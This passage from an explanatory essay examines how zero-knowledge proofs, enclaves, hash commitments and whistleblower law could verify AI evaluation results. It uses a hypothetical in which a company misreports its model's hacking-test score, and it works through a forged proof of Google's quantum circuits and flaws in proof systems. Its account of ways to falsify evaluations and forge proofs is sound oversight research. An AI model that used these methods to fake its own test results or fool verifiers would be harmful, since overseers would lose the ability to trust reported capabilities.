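Sable's proofs add about $64 to the cost of running a mid-sized model on 1,000 texts, while an enclave with an overhead of 3% would add four cents. For a model with tens of billions of parameters, a company could afford to prove a few hundred short answers, but proving most of what the model writes in a day would still be prohibitively expensive. Bicakci is more pessimistic and considers proofs prohibitively expensive for models of this size.

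For hacking tests, the enclave's other advantages matter more. It can run tasks that are too long for current provers, because its only limit is the memory that the model needs anyway. In principle, the computer that B is trying to break into could also run inside the enclave, and the attestation would then cover the target's software, which a proof of B's answers would not. Trask and colleagues mention cybersecurity tests as a possible later use, but their trial used only written prompts.

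A zero-knowledge proof is better evidence than an attestation for strangers, who can check it without trusting Intel, Google or the person who ran the test. They can also check an attestation's signature, but if someone has extracted the chip's key since the test, they can't tell a genuine attestation from a later forgery. A public log or timestamp from the time of the test helps, unless the forger already had the key by then.

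A flaw in a proof system might let Tarn prove something false, but B's weights stay on Tarn's machines. If an enclave fails, the result may be false and the weights may also be stolen. A company with a very dangerous model might therefore refuse to load it into an enclave in somebody else's data centre, and a regulator might refuse to trust an enclave in the company's own data centre.

### The model's owner has to load the weights

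An enclave can keep B's weights secret from everyone involved, but someone who has the weights must first load them, and Ruth doesn't have them. An engineer with access to B could rent an enclave from a cloud company and upload the weights, but that would still send a copy outside Tarn. Encryption would reduce the potential harm but wouldn't make the upload legal, and the weights could leak if the enclave had a flaw.

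Enclaves are more useful to a regulator or an auditor following up Ruth's report. They would know from the log which checkpoint to ask for and what kind of tasks to try. Tarn would not have to show anyone the weights or build an integer version of B, and the regulator could keep its questions secret from Tarn. Tarn would have fewer good reasons to refuse, but it still could unless a contract or a law obliged it to load B.

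## When a valid proof supports a false claim

A stranger who checks a zero-knowledge proof doesn't have to trust Tarn or a chip maker, but does have to trust a good deal of software. Some of it runs the proof system, and the rest defines what the proof is about, such as the program that counts B's successes. A mistake in either can produce a proof that passes every check but supports a false claim. This happened in 2026, when Google used a proof to disclose a discovery it considered too dangerous to publish in full.

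### Google's withheld circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin payments and much of the web's traffic. It is secure only while nobody can work out a secret key from the matching public key. A large enough quantum computer could do that with Shor's algorithm, published in 1994. No such computer exists yet, and how large it must be depends on how efficiently people can run the algorithm.

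At the end of March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, announced two quantum circuits in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations on qubits, a quantum computer's units of memory. One circuit needed at most 1,200 qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time. The other needed 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. These are error-corrected qubits, each made from hundreds of physical ones. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in about nine minutes, after completing the half of the work that is the same for every key. Earlier estimates of the number of physical qubits were nearly 20 times higher.

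Google's researchers had published their earlier circuits of this kind in full, but they withheld these because a detailed design might help attackers. A software maker can often fix a flaw in months, but the world needs years to replace its cryptography. Saying nothing was also risky, because people who overestimate the difficulty of an attack may put off preparing for it. An unsupported claim could do harm too, since a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) says that Google consulted the US government before publishing the figures with a zero-knowledge proof. Tarn would face a similar choice if it wanted to show that B can write working attacks.

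### What the proof checked

The proof covers only one step of Shor's algorithm, adding two points on the curve that Bitcoin uses. The full algorithm repeats this step 28 times, and each repetition needs about 197,000 further gates to look up values in tables. If the step itself takes 2.7 million gates, the total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

which is within the announced 90 million.

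Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit as its input and does four things:

1. It hashes the circuit and publishes the hash as a commitment.
2. It derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own bytes.
3. It simulates the circuit on each input and checks the answer. (An ordinary computer can do this because the circuits use only certain kinds of operation.)
4. It counts the qubits and gates, and stops with an error if they exceed the stated limits. For the smaller circuit these are 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations of all kinds.

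Google then ran the program in SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine from Succinct. This kind of software imitates a simple processor and proves that it carried out every instruction correctly, so developers can prove the result of almost any program without designing a special proof for it.

Testing a sample of inputs cannot show that a circuit is always right, but Shor's algorithm doesn't need it to be. A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs makes the algorithm fail at most 1% of the time. If a circuit were wrong more often than that, its chance of passing 9,024 random tests would be less than

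0.99<sup>9024</sup> ≈ 2<sup>−130</sup>

Google could have kept altering a bad circuit to get new tests, but no feasible number of attempts would have overcome those odds. An auditor could not copy this part of the method for Tarn's evaluation. It requires a computer to generate as many tests as needed, which is possible for the sums that check a circuit, but experts have to write hacking tasks.

### The forged proof

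About two weeks later, Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof that passed the same verifier. It was supposedly for a quantum circuit with much better figures (1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates), but Ryan had no such circuit. The forgery relied on two main flaws in Google's checking program, as Trail of Bits explains in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*.

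One flaw let Ryan hide gates from the counter. Every operation in a circuit file is supposed to have a code from 0 to 17. The program looks up the code in one table to decide whether to add to the gate count, and in a second table to get the instructions for performing the operation. It never checked that the code was in the permitted range, presumably because each extra check makes proving slower. Ryan used codes above 17, so the first lookup ran past the end of its table into the second one, where it read the instructions for performing a Toffoli gate. The program then performed the gate without counting it, and reported zero Toffoli gates for a circuit that used 5,980,691.

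The other flaw let Ryan erase information. Operations in a quantum circuit like Google's have to be reversible, so the circuit can't just erase an intermediate result when it needs the space. Clearing the result properly takes extra gates or qubits. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, but Google's program didn't check that these were three different qubits. If all three are the same qubit, a 1 flips to 0 and a 0 stays 0, so the qubit always ends up as 0. Once Ryan could erase qubits, the "quantum" circuit could be an ordinary one. A real quantum circuit built on the same method would have needed about 512 more qubits.

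Ryan still had to find a more compact way to do division, because the first version that worked used 1,288 qubits, 113 more than Google's smaller circuit. According to the code's documentation, *quantum zk proof poc*, generating the final proof took about four hours on four H100 GPUs.

SP1 worked correctly. It proved that Ryan knew an input that Google's program accepted, which was true. But the program also accepted files that were not quantum circuits, so the proof did not show that Ryan had an efficient quantum circuit. The forgery was obvious because he claimed zero gates. If a dishonest person had claimed a believable number, nobody could have told the proof from a genuine one.

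### The patch and what came after

Google repaired the program and issued a revised paper in mid-April with new proofs for its unchanged circuits. Checking an SP1 proof requires a verification key, a value that identifies the exact program the proof is about. The repaired program has a new key, so proofs made with the old program no longer pass.

Ryan had shown that someone without the circuits could have made Google's original proof. That weakened the proof as evidence, but it was no reason to think that Google lacked the circuits. The doubt did not last long, because on 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published his own design with complete code, so anyone can now test a circuit of this kind directly. PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) puts his smaller circuit at 1,192 qubits and about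 2.4 million Toffoli gates, compared with 1,175 and 2.7 million for Google's.

Disclosure by proof works in practice. For two months, Google's readers could check the evidence for a precise claim about a file they could not see, and the claim was right. Babbush and colleagues believe earlier demonstrations had only proved flaws that were already public. But readers who would once have relied on quantum computing experts had to rely on programming languages, compilers and proof systems instead. Trail of Bits describes this as redistributing trust rather than removing it.

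Ryan found the flaws only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for making the proofs. If Google had kept the checking program secret, the program would have had the same flaws and fewer honest people would have been looking for them.

Craig Gidney, who found the improvement behind the circuits, no longer favours this kind of disclosure. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) wrote, "We should just publish openly." Announcing a secret solution draws more people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals or governments can also learn from a proof whom to threaten for the secret.

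The first two objections are weaker for AI models. Schrottenloher could work from Google's earlier papers, but nobody could reconstruct B's weights from a proof of its score. The objections would still matter if Tarn proved that B had broken into a particular program, because attackers would then know that the program had a flaw. Exposing the prover is more dangerous for a whistleblower than for Google, since a proof that requires a secret file shows that its maker has the file.

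### Flaws in the proof systems

Google's mistake was in a program it had written for one purpose. Researchers have also found serious flaws in the proof systems themselves, which many projects use.

The commonest involves Fiat–Shamir, the method of taking the verifier's random questions from a hash. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports the same mistake in six systems, including Jolt and Expander. In each, the verifier used certain numbers in its checks but left them out of the hash. The prover could therefore see the question before choosing those numbers. Suppose that once the question is fixed, a check comes down to

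3v + 5 = 26

where v is a number from the proof. An honest prover's v comes from running the program. A cheat just solves the equation and sends v = 7. The real attacks required solving a few such equations together, or slightly harder ones. To show how bad this was, OtterSec invited readers to "prove" that they had a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

Fixing each system took one or two lines of code. Four teams did so within a week of being told, and the other two took three to four months. Ordinary testing misses such mistakes because it uses an honest prover. OtterSec also blames academic papers, which usually describe a live verifier and leave programmers to work out what to hash.

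Even a correct use of Fiat–Shamir can fail. In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack on its use with GKR, the technique of checking a computation layer by layer with sumcheck. Several provers for language models work this way. The attack uses a program that computes the Fiat–Shamir hash itself, which lets it anticipate the verifier's question. For any program, the attackers could build another that gives the same output on every input, and then "prove" a false output for the new one. The safety of such a proof therefore depends on how the program is written as well as what it computes. Because the attack needs a specially built program, a verifier who insists on a standard version of the model's code is much safer than one who accepts whatever code the prover supplies.

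SP1 has had flaws of its own. In early 2025, Guibas's *SP1 Security Update* disclosed three, one of them in a library that SP1 relied on. One flaw was that parts of the verifier didn't check a marker showing that a program had finished, so a cheat could pass off an unfinished run as complete and attach false results to it. Auditors had already reviewed that code, according to the advisory on GitLab. Succinct fixed the flaws and told its customers, but LambdaClass, a company that had helped find the flaws, thought Succinct was treating them with too little urgency and publicised them itself, according to Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security*. In April 2026, the month of Ryan's forgery, OSV's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* listed another serious flaw. Nobody had demonstrated a full attack with it, and version 6.1.0 fixed it.

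The first two known exploits of live systems of this kind, only one of them a theft, took advantage of a much simpler error. Groth16, one of the proof systems that Londhe and colleagues tested for emails, needs a set of preparatory numbers. A proof consists of three values, A, B and C, and the verifier in effect checks that

A·B = α·β + S·γ + C·δ

Here S comes from the public statement, and the four Greek letters come from the preparation. All these numbers are in an encoded form that anyone can copy or negate but nobody can decode. The last step of the preparation replaces δ with a secret random value. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that two cryptocurrency projects, Veil and Foom, skipped that step, which left γ and δ equal. An attacker could then use α as A, β as B and −S as C. The last two terms cancel, so the equation holds for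 any statement, true or false.

In February 2026 someone used this error to take about $5,000 from Veil. Well-meaning hackers withdrew more than a million dollars from Foom before a thief could. A security firm had audited Veil, but Rekt's *Default Settings* reports that the firm's contract did not cover the part of Veil that checks proofs. zkSecurity admits that it could have missed the error too, because clients often don't show auditors how they deployed a system.

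### What audits and machine-checked proofs cover

In an audit, experts read the code and look for mistakes. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that the software matches its specification on every possible input, with a computer checking the proof. The Ethereum Foundation has a $20 million project to formally verify proof systems. Veridise quotes the project's Alexander Hicks as saying that verifying a virtual machine's instructions once took months or several hundred thousand dollars, and now takes one expert about ten weeks.

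A flaw in stwo-cairo, the proof system behind the Starknet blockchain, shows how much both methods can leave out. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof that the system's equations correspond to a genuine run of a program. The work uncovered a missing range check and led the developers to strengthen another part of the design. But the theorem assumes that the parts fit together correctly and that the system's lookup sums balance, as they do in the LogUp method.

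In June 2026 the developers reorganised some code and accidentally left one of those sums out of the Fiat–Shamir hash. A cheat could then choose a value that made a false total balance. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) describes how an AI system found the flaw soon afterwards and forged a proof of a wrong multiplication. The theorem was still true, but the verifier no longer enforced one of its assumptions. An outside firm had audited the code in July 2025, before the flaw existed. Starknet held about $400 million of its users' assets, but none were at risk from outsiders because only an authorised prover can submit proofs.

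The same limits apply to SP1. According to Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube*, SP1's developers and the firm Nethermind have verified the processor's core instructions against the official specification. This verification could not have prevented Ryan's forgery, because the processor correctly ran a faulty program. Guibas had warned in 2025 that a virtual machine can't make up for an insecure program. The April 2026 flaw was in another component, which checks proofs of parts of a run so that SP1 can combine them.

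Provers for AI models are newer, and fewer people have examined them. Trail of Bits spent 11 weeks of work on EZKL, a tool for proving model inference, according to its listing for *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025). EZKL's *Security* page warns that a missing equation could let a false statement pass. FlashProve-Next comes with some machine-checked theorems, but according to Song, no computer has checked that the program that builds the equations matches the abstract version in the theorems, and parts of the argument that the commitments are secure are also unchecked.

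The demand for speed adds to the risk. Every equation in a proof adds time, so developers look for ones they can remove. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) warns that removing the wrong one lets a prover claim answers that the model never gave. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a tool that can catch some of these errors by feeding false intermediate values to the software that turns programs into equations. The tool found 13 bugs in four such toolchains. Seven of them affected soundness, and the developers have fixed six of those.

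### What a regulator should require

Suppose Tarn sends a regulator a proof that B solves only 15 of the 200 tasks, and the regulator has never used the system that produced the proof.

The regulator should first ask for all the source code that determines what the number 15 means: the model's code, the scoring program and the program that checks the proof. It should be able to compile this code itself and get the same verification key. Reviewers should then read the code assuming that Tarn has written the weights file to make it produce a false result. Google's program went wrong because it didn't check that its secret input was well formed, and a scoring program that didn't check B's weights might fail to count some of B's successes. The regulator would be safer still if it supplied its own scoring program and a standard version of the model's code.

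It should also pay outsiders to attack the exact version that Tarn used. It could ask them to prove something impossible, such as that a model solved 201 of 200 tasks. An audit of last year's version is not enough, as the stwo-cairo flaw showed. The review should cover the settings and any preparatory step as well as the code.

Even then, someone may find a flaw after the regulator has accepted the proof. Tarn should therefore have to keep the prompts, the answers and B, so that it can make a new proof with repaired software. Google could replace its proofs within weeks because it still had the circuits. The regulator could also ask for a second proof from an unrelated system, or rerun some of the tasks in an enclave. Starknet's protection of allowing only a trusted party to make proofs would not work here, because the prover is the company under suspicion.

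How much of this is worth doing depends on what Tarn wants to prove. The regulator could fairly readily accept a proof that B solves 61 tasks, since a company has little reason to forge evidence against its own product. A proof that B solves only 15 would let Tarn keep selling it, so the regulator should keep the right to test B directly if the proof system turns out to be faulty.

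## What an employee can do alone, and what needs the company or a regulator

A regulator can't question Tarn's figures for B until somebody gives it a reason to. Ruth can do that, and she can prove part of her story on a laptop. For the rest she needs Tarn, or an authority that can give Tarn orders. Here are the seven claims from her case, with the person who could make each proof:

| Claim | Who can make the proof | Access and computing power | What the recipient learns |
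|---|---|---|---|
| The log existed by 3 April | Ruth | The log and a laptop, for a few seconds | The date, and the contents if Ruth opens the commitment |
| The email came from Tarn | Ruth, if Tarn's server signed it | The complete email and a laptop, usually for under a minute | The sending company and the passage Ruth reveals |
| B wrote a working attack for task 17 | Tarn | B's weights, an integer version of B, a prover, and a GPU for a few minutes if B is mid-sized | The answer, and that weights with a certain commitment produce it |
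| B solves 61 of 200 tasks | Tarn, alone or with a regulator | The same, for about five GPU-hours if the tasks are short; or an enclave, with little extra computing | The score, and a commitment to the weights behind it |
| Customers get B, but the report describes A | Tarn, when customers or inspectors challenge it | Both checkpoints, and a proof or attestation for each answer in the sample | Whether A and B differ, and whether the tested model could have given those answers |
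| Tarn trained B on hacking exercises | Tarn | The training data and intermediate checkpoints; about a GPU-month for 10,000 steps of light fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model | That the recorded steps lead to B |
| Managers knew | Nobody, though Ruth can prove which addresses a signed email names | The email and a laptop | The addresses, but not who read the email |

### Why Ruth can't prove what B does

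Only someone who has the weights can produce an inference proof. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the company produces a proof and returns it with each answer.

A colleague of Ruth's who could load B would still have to rewrite it as an integer model, check that the new version could still solve hacking tasks, adapt a prover to B's architecture and find available GPUs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the finished proof would generally reveal the model's architecture. A stranger would also need something from Tarn to connect the commitment to B.

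The colleague would also need permission, because access to B for testing may not cover building a proof against the company. Using Tarn's machines for that could be grounds for dismissal and, depending on the country and the contract, might break computer misuse or trade secret laws.

*Beyond Training* rates inference proofs as roughly five to ten years from use. Companies may well be able to use them sooner after this year's progress, but even with faster provers, Ruth would not have the weights.

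If B is already on sale, a security researcher with a customer account can run a simpler test by giving it a similar task. Nobody inside Tarn has to do anything, but Tarn's filters may block the answer, and the researcher won't know which checkpoint produced it.

### Identify the record, then compel the company

Ruth doesn't have to copy the log if she can tell an authority exactly which log to ask for. This could work as follows:

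1. Ruth describes the record. It is the test of B on the 200 hacking tasks, it ran in the last week of March, it has a total of 61, and a colleague emailed it to two managers. If she lawfully has a hash of the log, she includes it.
2. She reports this to an authority with the legal power to demand documents.
3. The authority orders Tarn to preserve its test records, then to hand over every run of the 200 tasks on any checkpoint since March. A broad request stops Tarn from choosing one favourable run. It also reveals less about the source than a request for a single file would.
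4. The authority hashes the log it receives and compares the result with Ruth's hash.
5. If it still has doubts, it has B tested, for example in an enclave.

The authority can find the log from the description alone. A matching hash would also show that nobody has changed the file since Ruth read it. If Tarn handed over an altered version in which B solves only 19 tasks, the hash wouldn't match. A mismatch wouldn't prove tampering, though, because exporting the log in another format would also change its hash, so the authority would then ask for the original file and the backups. If Ruth had hashed the log line by line in a Merkle tree, she could also show which lines had changed. Tarn would find it hard to blame the file format if the only differences were in the total and in 42 lines that had changed from successes to failures.

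A hash can't bring back a deleted log. But deleting one after an official order would be much riskier for Tarn than keeping quiet about a bad result, because destroying evidence at that point is a crime in many countries, and Tarn would also have to deal with the email, the backups and the colleague who sent the log.

This design depends on an authority that is able and willing to act. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the obvious law to try it under. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is unclear what happens after an employee reports a danger when no law has been broken. The state's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, the Attorney General has no clear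 mandate to step in, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction.

Ruth is in a better position if the limit of 40 tasks is part of Tarn's published framework, because selling B would then break the law. But these duties apply to Tarn only if it has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model and earns over $500 million a year. In January 2026 LawAI knew of only one such company, OpenAI.

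The authority also needs people who can read an evaluation log. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Its findings suggest that whistleblower programmes work better when they have enough staff and money and offer rewards, protection, anonymity and advice. A programme can do all of this without requiring whistleblowers to arrive with proof.

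### Reasonable belief is enough

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who turn out to be wrong, provided they had good reason for what they said. SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe". Ruth has read the log and the email, which should give her ample cause. Even if the log turned out to contain a scoring error, she would still have had reasonable cause when she made her report.

Ruth could use SB 53 in two ways. Any employee can report that a company has broken the law, for instance with a misleading safety report. Employees responsible for managing serious safety risks can also report a danger that breaks no law, but the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. LawAI points out that a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. So the danger that criminals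 will use B as a tool wouldn't qualify. Ruth's stronger complaint is that Tarn misled the public about what it was selling.

Federal law could go further. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that federal law has used this standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe to happen first. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment was still only a proposal in August. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Recital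 172 of the EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

A cryptographic proof would therefore add little to Ruth's legal protection, though it might persuade a busy official to open her case first. It also wouldn't help her prove that Tarn fired her for speaking up, which may be the hardest thing to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. SB 53 reverses the burden of proof in such disputes, but the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000.

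A proof also doesn't change whom Ruth can safely tell. FindLaw's text of the California statute lists the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, so Ruth could not rely on that list if she sent a newspaper a proof that revealed a single sentence of the email.

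### Intake services

Some people will not go to an authority alone. Trapp, writing for Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, reports that over 70% of whistleblower complaints are dismissed or withdrawn without action. In 2025 the lab worked with Psst, a nonprofit that runs a "digital safe" for reports. The safe is meant to keep a report sealed until someone else at the same company reports the same kind of problem, then release both together.

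The lab built a prototype that matches reports without anyone reading them. Ruth's computer encrypts her report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst's lawyers, can decrypt it. It then splits the encrypted report into pieces and sends them to servers run by different organisations. When a second report arrives with the same labels, such as "Tarn, safety testing", each server sends its pieces to the recipient.

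Splitting works because a few points can determine a curve. Suppose the secret is 42 and Ruth's computer picks the line y = 42 + 5x. It gives the first server the value at x = 1, which is 47, the second server 52 and the third 57. Any two servers can use their points to work out the line and find its value at x = 0, which is 42. One server alone can't, because for every possible secret there is a line that passes through its point. The system still works if one of the three servers fails, and a single dishonest server can't release the report early.

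The service can also require a credential showing that the person belongs to the company, though lawyers or journalists still have to check the report. If Ruth's colleague never comes forward, Ruth's warning about B could stay in the safe while Tarn keeps selling B, so a report about an immediate danger should not wait for a match.

### Commitments that companies make in advance

If Ruth identifies the log and an authority demands it, a lot still depends on what Tarn has kept. Companies could commit to their records as they make them, before anyone has complained:

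1. Whenever Tarn saves a checkpoint that it means to test or sell, it adds a salted commitment to the weights to a public log.
2. After every evaluation, it commits to the full record, including the checkpoint, the tasks, the settings, the answers and the scores. Each entry has a serial number and a timestamp.
3. Its safety reports cite the entries they rely on.
4. Outside organisations regularly save the log's Merkle root and compare their copies.
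5. When an employee reports a problem, the authority orders Tarn to open the relevant entries.

The public sees only how many entries there are and when Tarn added them, although even that could tell competitors something about Tarn's pace.

The saved roots prevent Tarn from quietly rewriting the log. Suppose the log has four entries on Monday and eight on Friday. Friday's root should be the hash of Monday's root, which covers entries 1 to 4, and a second value, which covers entries 5 to 8. Tarn publishes the second value, so anyone who saved Monday's root can hash the two together and compare the result with Friday's root. If Tarn has changed or removed any of the first four entries, the two won't match.

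Browsers already rely on logs of this kind. Certificate Transparency now records billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Bicakci recommends the same structure for storing attested evaluations. Anthropic keeps a ledger of software flaws, which suggests that a leading AI company could manage such a log for its test records.

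*IMMACULATE* (2026) would extend commitments to the answers customers receive. The company publishes a hash of its model at deployment. As the model generates an answer, the company stores the model's scores for possible next words, about 1 kilobyte per token, and sends the customer a commitment to them with the answer. A service that generated a billion tokens a day would have to store about a terabyte of scores daily. The company could delete this data after a fixed period if nobody asked for an audit, so Ruth would have to report before then.

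If Tarn had kept such a log honestly, the authority could settle her case quickly by asking Tarn to open every entry for the 200 hacking tasks. Tarn would have to produce the record in which B solves 61, because no other file would match the commitment from March.

Tarn might never commit to B's log. The authority would then have Ruth's account of a test but no matching entry. The missing entry would itself be a violation if the law required Tarn to record every test. If the law didn't, the missing entry would prove little, and the authority would have to go back to demanding the file. A timestamped hash from Ruth would be most useful in this case, because it would be the only record of the log fixed before the dispute.

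Tarn could also write a false log in which B solves 19 tasks and commit to that. The commitment would be valid, but Tarn would have to decide to lie as soon as the test ended, before it knew who might complain, and everyone who had seen the real log would have to stay quiet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests letting employees confidentially view some of the claims their employer makes to inspectors. If Tarn's testers could see the committed log, Ruth would notice the false count and could report it without taking any files.

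The authority could also retest the committed checkpoint. If B really averaged 19 successes under the same conditions, its total would typically vary by about four from run to run, so a new result near 61 would show that the log was false.

A more careful liar would commit to A's weights under B's name. A new test would then give about 22, so Tarn would appear within its limit. To catch this, the authority would have to challenge some of the answers customers receive, have inspectors hash the files on Tarn's servers, or get B's digest from an engineer who had written it down.

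### Hashes in court

If the case goes to court, whoever offers the log as evidence has to show that it is what they say it is. U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* contains the two most relevant rules, which took effect in December 2017. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify that a copy has the same hash as the original, and usually doesn't have to appear in court to authenticate it. Rule 902(13) allows a similar certificate for records generated by an electronic system that produces accurate results. The other side must receive notice and can challenge the certificate.

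*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of a technician in San Diego who copies a suspect's phone and sends the copy to an examiner in Atlanta. Without Rule 902(14), both would have to testify. The rule lets the technician certify that the hashes match, so only the examiner has to appear unless the defence raises a timely objection.

Both rules deal only with authenticity. Tarn could still object that the log is irrelevant or unreliable, or that it contains hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court. Machine-recorded commands and running times are not hearsay, because no person stated them. The colleague's email is a person's statement, but US courts often admit what employees wrote about their work when the other side uses it against their employer.

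Ruth's own hash has a smaller role because Rule 902(14) requires an original and a copy, so a hash alone can't authenticate the log. Once Tarn has produced the log, a hash that matches Ruth's would support her testimony that this was the file she read.

In the EU, a court can't reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic. If the timestamp comes from a "qualified" provider, the court presumes that the date is accurate and the data hasn't changed since, unless someone shows otherwise. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* sets technical standards for these providers. They have to keep their signing keys in certified devices, use approved hash functions, and accept requests through the RFC 3161 protocol. A timestamp on Bitcoin's ledger may be just as hard to forge, but it doesn't get this presumption.

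Zero-knowledge proofs would be less familiar to a judge. Neither US rule mentions them, so a party would probably need experts to explain why the method is reliable, and the other side could bring up the forged proof about Google's circuits. They could still help companies in court. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) describes litigants who may have to reveal trade secrets to prove a claim or defence. A proof could let Tarn answer a question about B without giving the weights to the other side's experts.

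### Does a whistleblower need a proof at all?

Searches of the web and the research literature found proposals and prototypes, but no case of a whistleblower using a zero-knowledge proof. The closest practical work is probably Starling's redaction tool, which came out of a war-crimes investigation rather than an employee's report about an employer.

One explanation is that simpler methods exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, with long precedent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year. It rates having an AI system read the secret files and output only a conclusion as moderately feasible, with a timeline of one to four years. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*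 (2024) suggests that visiting inspectors check which code a developer is running and whether it carries out its evaluations properly, and interview key staff about their concerns.

These methods have weaknesses too. A company can hide code from inspectors, falsify its logs, or move the work to an organisation the inspectors don't know about. Whistleblowing fails if only a few loyal people know the secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3. But far fewer people would see any one test log, and the number may fall as AI systems take over more of the work.

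Proofs are most useful when no inspector can be allowed to see the secret. Rival countries face this problem when verifying nuclear weapons, and in 2014 researchers at Princeton proposed a way to use neutrons to confirm that two warheads match without revealing their design. A regulator in Tarn's own country, however, can examine the log in confidence, and a court can seal it.

Some advocates of verification also want proofs because they think companies lack the kind of right to privacy that people have. They argue that a company effectively confesses if it refuses a check that demonstrably reveals nothing it may legitimately keep secret. They cite cryptocurrency exchanges as an example. Kraken let customers verify that its accounts included their balances, but FTX did not, and it collapsed in 2022 after spending billions of dollars of its customers' money.

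But other exchanges that offered no such proof were solvent. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often honest companies refuse. Suppose 10% of companies are hiding a dangerous result, and 95% of those would refuse a check. If half of the honest companies also refused, a refusal would raise the chance that a company was hiding something from 10% to only about 17%. If just 5% of the honest companies refused, it would raise the chance to about 68%.

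An honest company still has good reasons to refuse some of these checks. Tarn would have to build an integer version of B to prove B's score in zero knowledge, and it might have to trust someone else to house the weights in their building to use an enclave. Refusing either check would be weak evidence against Tarn. Tarn would find it much harder to explain a refusal to publish a salted hash of each checkpoint and test log, because publishing the hashes takes almost no work and doesn't reveal what is in the files.
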